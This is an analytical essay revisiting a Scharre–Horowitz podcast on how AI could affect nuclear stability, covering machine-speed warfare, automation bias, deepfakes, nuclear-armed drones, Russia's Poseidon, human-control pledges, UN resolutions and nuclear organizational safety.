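Software can react faster than people, so an autonomous aircraft might evade air defenses or win a dogfight more often than a piloted one. Over many engagements, the side with more automation could set a pace its opponent could not match. Some Chinese scholars have imagined a "battlefield singularity," in which events move faster than humans can decide.

A nuclear-armed state on the slower side might fear that it would lose before its leaders understood what was happening. Horowitz and colleagues think it could respond by putting its nuclear forces on higher alert, automating more of the launch process, giving field commanders advance authority to launch (pre-delegation), or adopting a doctrine of striking first. Each step would help it act before it was defeated, but would leave fewer safeguards if something went wrong. The 2026 essay adds that people under time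 pressure tend to rely on quick judgments instead of careful reasoning.

Conventional AI could also directly make a state doubt its second-strike capability. Drones and software that sorts surveillance data might help an enemy find mobile missile launchers and submarines. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that this would make a disarming strike practical. An attacker would have to track every launcher at once and hit each one before it moved, and a single surviving weapon could destroy a city. Small underwater drones have limited batteries, short-range sensors and poor communications. But a government that wrongly believed its forces were exposed might still raise its alert level. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warns that fear of being left behind could push a state toward more automation or launch on warning.

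AI could also have the opposite effect. Much of it comes from commercial companies and spreads quickly, so it could help weaker militaries catch up and depend less on nuclear weapons. Both guests also hoped it would give leaders a clearer view and more time.

In the 2026 essay, Horowitz raises another objection to his own argument. Nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat, even at short notice, so a faster war would not necessarily weaken deterrence. This is a good reason to doubt that leaders would be caught without a plan, but it is less reassuring if the plan is to use nuclear weapons early. Horowitz and colleagues say that Pakistan has indicated it might use limited nuclear strikes to end a conventional war it was losing, and a faster defeat would bring it to that decision sooner. An attack on communications that serve both conventional and nuclear forces could also make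 a conventional war look like the start of a nuclear one.

### What the evidence says about speed

There is little direct evidence that machine speed changes nuclear posture. Horowitz acknowledges in the 2026 essay that military use of AI is too recent for an empirical judgment. The 2010 "flash crash," in which automated trading helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars of market value within minutes, shows that automated systems can do damage faster than people can stop it, but it is not evidence of what a nuclear-armed government would do if it feared such an event.

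Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games that Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran with officers, officials and academics from several countries. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that could exploit a cyber weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack. The games support the broader worry that new technology can make a first strike tempting. But they varied cyber weaknesses, not the speed of the fighting, and the groups that could exploit a weakness had an advantage rather than a fear of losing. Payne's simulations included deadlines, but language models made the decisions.

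Horowitz and colleagues cite a 1995 article by the political scientist Dan Reiter, subtitled "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen," which gives some grounds for optimism. If states seldom attack because they expect to be attacked, fear of losing quickly may be a weaker motive than Horowitz suggests. This objection applies most to the idea that speed alone would make a state strike first. It applies less to earlier steps, such as raising alert levels or delegating launch authority, which a state can take without attacking anyone and which make an accident more dangerous. Reiter's article also appeared long before any military could fight at machine speed.

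Autonomy in conventional weapons is likely to keep growing in the meantime. In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz expect militaries to buy millions of drones that they will struggle to manage without AI. They consider these drones far less risky than automated nuclear launch because each one does much less damage. In 2018, however, Horowitz worried about how fast a war fought with many such systems would move, and that speed depends little on how much damage each drone can do.

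### Deepfakes

Horowitz said that AI outside nuclear forces could worsen a crisis through faster warfare, accidents involving conventional autonomous weapons, and deepfakes, which Scharre had already mentioned. A convincing deepfake could inflame the public or make an adversary's intentions harder to read. Like VRYAN's figures, it could also make leaders more likely to believe a false alarm.

P. W. Singer has observed that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images, which shows that fabricated material can reach the leaders of nuclear-armed states. It doesn't show that a fake has changed a military decision. A government can check a video against its own intelligence or ask the other side about it, so the danger is greatest when leaders think they have only minutes to act.

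### Horowitz's position in 2026

Horowitz still considers second-strike confidence fundamental, but his 2026 essay adds an account of how trust in a technology changes over time. During early hype, people believe a system works better than it does, and automation bias is most dangerous. Disappointment can then produce a "trust gap," in which the technology improves but users do not believe it has. Similarly, Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones. Experience eventually brings expectations closer to reality, though Horowitz notes that early accidents can turn an organization against a technology altogether.

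Too little trust can also be dangerous, because an officer who ignores a good system might not catch a false alarm that the system could have exposed. But Horowitz thinks a small trust gap could be useful in missile warning, since some doubt about even an effective algorithm protects against automation bias.

In Horowitz's account, beliefs about AI progress affect the nuclear risk. He expects the most danger when militaries are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system with unsolved safety problems. Slow progress would reduce the risk of accidents because militaries would wait, and fast progress might reduce it because the systems would become reliable sooner. To illustrate the uncertainty, he cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected that an algorithm would be able to do mathematical research by itself in about 45 years. AI systems already do such research, far sooner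 than the survey predicted.

Fast progress could also increase some risks. Horowitz's doubts about tracking submarines and mobile missiles depend on algorithms, batteries and communications improving at roughly the rate most experts expect. If they improve faster, he writes, surveillance will become a greater threat to second-strike capabilities. A state could then have more reliable warning software but also more reason to fear a first strike.

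## Where they disagree: military caution and shared rules

Scharre and Horowitz differed only in emphasis for most of the Future of Life Institute interview, but they disagreed openly about nuclear-armed drones. Scharre wanted an international norm against putting nuclear weapons on uninhabited vehicles, and suggested that an American secretary of defense could help start one by calling the idea dangerous in a speech. Air Force generals had repeatedly said that they did not want such weapons, but the US government had never formally stated this position.

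Scharre was worried about accidents. A drone can carry a nuclear weapon on patrol before anyone has decided to attack, whereas a missile, which is also uncrewed, makes a single one-way trip after that decision. Horowitz and colleagues point out that human control during a patrol would depend on a radio link and the drone's own software. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran, and the Iranian government obtained its technology. If a nuclear-armed drone were lost in the same way, a foreign government could get a bomb.

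Hackers are another danger. A military could cut a drone's radio link to make it harder to hack, but then it could not call the drone back, and malware could still get in through ground crews' maintenance software. The worst case in the paper, described there as less likely, is that a third party takes over one country's drone and attacks another country with it, and the victim blames the drone's owner.

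Bombers with crews aboard can still have accidents. In January 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire on patrol and crashed near the American base at Thule in Greenland. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, and the United States stopped routinely keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air. Some of the danger Scharre described therefore comes from the patrols themselves. But a crew can help when software fails. In 2007, a software fault knocked out navigation and some communications on a group of F-22 fighters as they crossed the international date line, and the pilots still flew them back safely.

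Horowitz agreed that nuclear-armed drones were "clearly a bad idea," but he thought they were a worse idea for the United States than for anyone else. A country such as North Korea, India or China might see them as a way to protect its ability to retaliate, especially if its alternative was missile silos vulnerable to a first strike. According to the joint paper, drones could stay in the air longer than crewed bombers, and an enemy cannot destroy an aircraft on the runway while it is flying. B-2 crews have flown missions of up to 40 hours, while uninhabited aircraft have flown for 80 hours and could stay up for days with refueling. But cheap drones would be easier to shoot down, so the poorer states that might want them most would gain less from them.

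Scharre had expected this objection. He conceded that North Korea would not care about a norm, but thought India might, because it wanted other countries to see it as a responsible great power. Horowitz called this "totally fair." They still disagreed about how many insecure states would give up a useful weapon for the sake of their reputation.

### Poseidon

Russia's Status-6 torpedo, now usually called Poseidon, provides some evidence about military caution. Vladimir Putin confirmed its existence in March 2018, six months before the podcast, and presented it as a response to American missile defenses. In October 2025 he announced that a Poseidon had run on its nuclear reactor for the first time after launch from a submarine. The test doesn't show that Russia has deployed the weapon, but it does show that Russia kept working on it for years after the podcast.

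Russia's stated motive for building Poseidon, an uninhabited nuclear weapon, was fear of losing its ability to retaliate, which fits Horowitz's argument. American disapproval did not stop Russia. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, Chris McGuire recalls that the United States had long complained about Poseidon, partly because of the risk of accidental use. But there was no international norm against such weapons, so Scharre's proposal remains untested.

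Poseidon might not fall under his norm anyway. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish launch platforms, such as bombers and submarines, which are supposed to return, from delivery vehicles, such as missiles and torpedoes, which are not. Poseidon is a delivery vehicle, and Scharre's main objection was to weapons that go on patrol. But it is slow enough to share some of a drone's problems. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would take about 41 hours to get from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, to New York. If the two governments agreed to stop fighting during that time, Russia would have to recall the torpedo, and radio works badly underwater. Supporters of a norm broad enough to cover Poseidon would have to explain why a torpedo that takes almost two days to arrive should be treated differently from a missile that takes half an hour.

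### Agreements with more parties

Scharre thought arms control became much harder as the number of countries involved grew. He said that if only two countries could make convincing deepfakes, they might agree not to use them in a crisis, but that no such agreement is possible once anybody can make one on a laptop. Arms control gets harder partly because two countries have only one relationship to manage, while the nine nuclear-armed countries have 36, and a weapon that reassures one of them may frighten several others.

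His oldest example was the naval treaties that the major powers signed after the First World War to limit their battleships. Japan came to believe it had gotten a bad deal and pulled out, and others followed. (Scharre placed the collapse in the 1920s, but Japan gave notice in 1934.) His other examples were treaties between Washington and Moscow that were strained by countries that hadn't signed them. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defenses. The United States left it in 2002 to build defenses against North Korea and Iran, which Russia suspected were aimed at its own missiles. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of land-based missiles that China, which hadn't signed, could still build. Russia cheated on it, and the United States withdrew in August 2019, less than a year after the podcast.

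These cases show that a two-party agreement can fail when its members have other rivals, but not that large agreements always fail. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment credits the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty with holding back the spread of nuclear weapons. Its non-nuclear members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work toward disarmament. Inspectors check compliance by accounting for uranium and plutonium. AI has no comparable material to count, and inspectors cannot tell from outside whether a warning center has installed new software.

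A ban on nuclear-armed drones would be easier than most AI agreements in one respect, because only nine governments would need to cooperate. The United States would also give up very little, which makes an American promise easy to obtain but less persuasive to a country that would be giving up something it wanted.

### Promises of human control

Since 2018, governments have made promises on the related question of whether people must control the use of nuclear weapons. These promises differ in how much of the process they cover.

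| Statement | What people must control | Does it reach early warning and decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Yes, if the action counts as critical |
| France and Britain | All actions critical to "informing and executing" their national decisions | Yes, with the same limit |
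| China and the United States, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI | Broad enough to do so, but does not name early warning |

The word "informing" makes the American, French and British statements broader than the one Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in 2024. Under the 2024 wording, software could detect an attack, judge its seriousness and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. Scharre feared that an officer would believe a false alarm, but an officer who did so and gave the order would not violate that wording. The broader statements also require a person at earlier stages, but it could be the same officer. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, adds that governments have not agreed on what "human in the loop"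 means and have no way to hold one another to it.

The promises also don't cover what happens after the first order. Pranay Vaddi, the other former official on ChinaTalk, described a future in which a president approves a general plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region then attack their targets without further approval. No American nuclear delivery system works this way now. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), Christopher Ford, a former senior arms control official at the State Department, goes further, seeing some logic in fully autonomous nuclear targeting once an all-out nuclear war has begun. He admits that this would hardly fit the Biden–Xi statement, which he considers an easy promise because few leaders would want to hand over the launch decision.

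McGuire's account supports the view that the United States gave up little by making its promise. When he suggested it at the White House in 2021, Pentagon officials found the idea odd, and he thinks the sentence got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review partly because they had more important things to argue about. France and Britain then adopted versions of it. American officials spent about two years persuading China to make a similar statement.

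This sequence is the best evidence for Scharre's view of norms. The United States announced a principle and three other nuclear powers followed. One was China, even though its officials worry about missing an attack and Horowitz had named it as a possible buyer of nuclear-armed drones. But China accepted only the narrow version, which left it free to automate its warning system, and its 2025 white paper returned to vaguer language. Horowitz's doubt was about weapons that states believe they need, and no government has yet given up such a weapon under these promises.

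### Votes at the United Nations

The widest attempt to set a common rule is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution of December 1, 2025. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until countries eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The preamble warns that AI could shorten the time to respond and mislead decision-makers, and it mentions automation bias. However, Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, and this one has no inspection system. States may voluntarily report what they have done.

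The resolution passed 118 to 9. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that all nuclear weapon states abstained or voted against it. Russia and the United States had already opposed it in committee, where the vote was 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

The United States, France and Britain have separately promised human control, so a vote against the resolution does not imply support for automated launch. American diplomats objected that a companion resolution on military AI in general, which Russia and North Korea also voted against, could lead to centralized global control of the technology. The United States had voted for a similar text the year before, but the Trump administration reversed that position. Still, the result shows how little support a broad rule has among the states it is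 meant to restrain. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, published by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, identifies rivalry and the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states as the resolution's main limits.

India's record so far gives little support to Scharre's tentative suggestion that it might care about seeming responsible. The resolution notes the declarations by China, the United States, France and Britain and urges other countries to make their own, but it cites none by Russia, India, Pakistan or North Korea. The promises therefore come mostly from countries with comparatively secure arsenals, whereas Horowitz thought Pakistan and North Korea might feel the strongest temptation to automate. A country that has made no declaration may still have no plans to automate anything, and Saalman found that India's military AI had little to do with nuclear weapons.

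Conventional autonomous weapons have been handled differently. Conn opened the podcast by mentioning an August 2018 expert meeting on them, held under a UN convention whose members decide by consensus. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in September that nearly 130 countries had accepted a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. In November they committed to developing rules by 2028. Russian opposition weakened the agreement, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and CNA's article of the same title (2026) reports that American opposition did too. The final text does not settle whether the rules will be legally binding.

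Scharre's point about numbers applies differently to the two processes. In the General Assembly, a majority could pass strong wording without the nuclear powers, while the Geneva talks needed the major arms producers, who could dilute the result. A consensus rule may be worth more if it comes, because the countries that build the weapons will have accepted it. So far there is only a plan to write one, and the faster conventional wars that worried Horowitz could begin before it is agreed.

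### How careful are nuclear organizations?

If shared rules are weak, much depends on how careful each military is on its own. Both guests expected militaries to be more cautious with nuclear weapons than with anything else. Scharre also took some comfort from what he described as the glacial pace of military purchasing.

American plans give this view mixed support. The Federation of American Scientists reports that AI is already part of some American nuclear command systems, and that updating those systems is a major part of a modernization program. In January 2026, the Pentagon adopted an "AI-first" strategy to speed up adoption across the military. Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI into nuclear command and control. Scharre and Depp, however, reported that nuclear uses of AI were a lower priority at the Pentagon, which suggests a slower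 pace, at least in the United States. Secrecy makes it hard to tell which account is more accurate.

The people who want more AI in these systems do not usually want it to make the launch decision. McGuire thinks AI will greatly improve early warning. Ford argues that a president facing an incoming attack now has only a few minutes to choose from a limited set of prepared options. AI might quickly estimate the military effects and civilian deaths of an alternative, such as a strike that spared certain targets. Ford compares this with the rushed decision a president would make today, which is a fair standard. But a president would have to trust estimates that nobody could check in the time available, and Ford also warns that overwhelmed people may start approving whatever the machine recommends.

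In February 2026, more than 60 specialists met in Washington at an event the Future of Life Institute helped to organize and fund. They generally considered AI for nuclear weapons research less risky than AI that advises on nuclear decisions, which they saw as potentially an extreme risk. One panelist said that slow human communication can prevent escalation because it leaves time for diplomacy. On that view, even an accurate system could do harm if leaders used the time it saved to act sooner.

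Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) gives the main reason to doubt that caution is enough. Sagan studied American nuclear operations during the Cold War and found serious failures in organizations that had strong reasons to avoid them. One happened during the Cuban Missile Crisis, on the night of October 25, 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm system incorrectly, so it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed war had started, and an officer had to stop them on the runway.

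The sabotage alarm and its connection to other bases were both meant to improve safety. Sagan argued that safeguards can create new ways to fail when a system is complex and its parts are tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly causes the next and people have little chance to intervene. Horowitz and colleagues draw on this idea and warn that automation can tighten the coupling. They also write that the nuclear safety record might make one less confident that bureaucracies can manage the risks, which makes their paper less reassuring than the guests were on air.

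Vaddi replies that the United States has learned from its accidents. Its missiles no longer use the liquid fuel that destroyed a Titan II in its silo in 1980, and its warheads rely less on explosives that a fire or an impact could set off. These changes make an accidental explosion much less likely, but they do not make warnings more accurate or officers more skeptical. Vaddi also thinks false alarms are now harder to produce, but the improvements he describes in detail concern the weapons.

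The caution that both guests described is real, but it is strongest where a mistake would be obvious. Almost nobody in these organizations proposes to let software start a nuclear war. A program that sorts warning data looks like an ordinary improvement, and it can enter service without the same debate. Slow purchasing helps only until the program is installed, and can delay repairs afterward. The Federation of American Scientists therefore suggests "firebreaks" that would require new tests and approval before an agency could move a tool from a supporting role into a more dangerous one.

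### Fewer weapons

Near the end of the interview, Conn said that many of these threats would be avoidable if countries did not have nuclear weapons. Scharre answered that people disagree about what the weapons are good for. Some believe they prevent conventional wars on the scale of the two world wars, so abolishing them would raise the risk of such wars. Others, including the former defense secretary Robert McNamara, have argued that they are useful only for deterring other nuclear weapons. Scharre thought a world without them might be worth the risk of more conventional war, but he did not see a safe way to get there.

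One reason, Horowitz explained, is that small differences matter more as arsenals shrink. In an invented example, if two rivals have 4,000 warheads each and one secretly keeps another 50, its arsenal is about 1% larger. If they have agreed to keep only 50 each, the same hidden warheads double its arsenal. Countries that do not trust each other might therefore race to rearm as they approached zero. This is a reason for careful inspection at low numbers, but a much weaker argument against cutting arsenals that are still in the thousands.

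Conn then asked why modernization could not at least mean smaller arsenals. Both guests thought it could. Horowitz said countries with more reliable weapons might feel able to keep fewer, and Scharre said fewer weapons would mean less destruction if a war happened. But Scharre expected countries to insist on mutual cuts, and thought deep American and Russian reductions would eventually depend on China.

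The world had about 15,000 nuclear warheads when they spoke. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated about 12,240 at the start of 2025. Most of the fall came from dismantling warheads that the United States and Russia had already retired, so it is a poor measure of change in the number ready for use. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The Trump administration promised a "new era" of arms control with more countries, but Kimball wrote in September that it had not engaged constructively with either Russia or China since then. He also wrote that all three countries were seeking to increase their deployed strategic weapons. Events since the podcast have supported Scharre's prediction that China would complicate further cuts.

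Fewer warheads would limit the damage if a false alarm started a war, but whether they would make such a war less likely depends on which weapons a country removes. Giving up missiles that it would have to launch quickly or lose could reduce the pressure to believe a warning, while giving up submarines, the weapons most likely to survive an attack, could increase that pressure.

Scharre's worry that modernization would serve "always" more than "never" is relevant even if no country disarms. He said that if governments were going to replace their aging systems anyway, they should redesign everything from the sensors to the launch order to reduce false alarms and accidents. The Federation of American Scientists has since proposed a practical version of this redesign, which would test nuclear-related AI together with its users under realistic conditions and measure how they jointly handle false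 alarms and deliberate deception.
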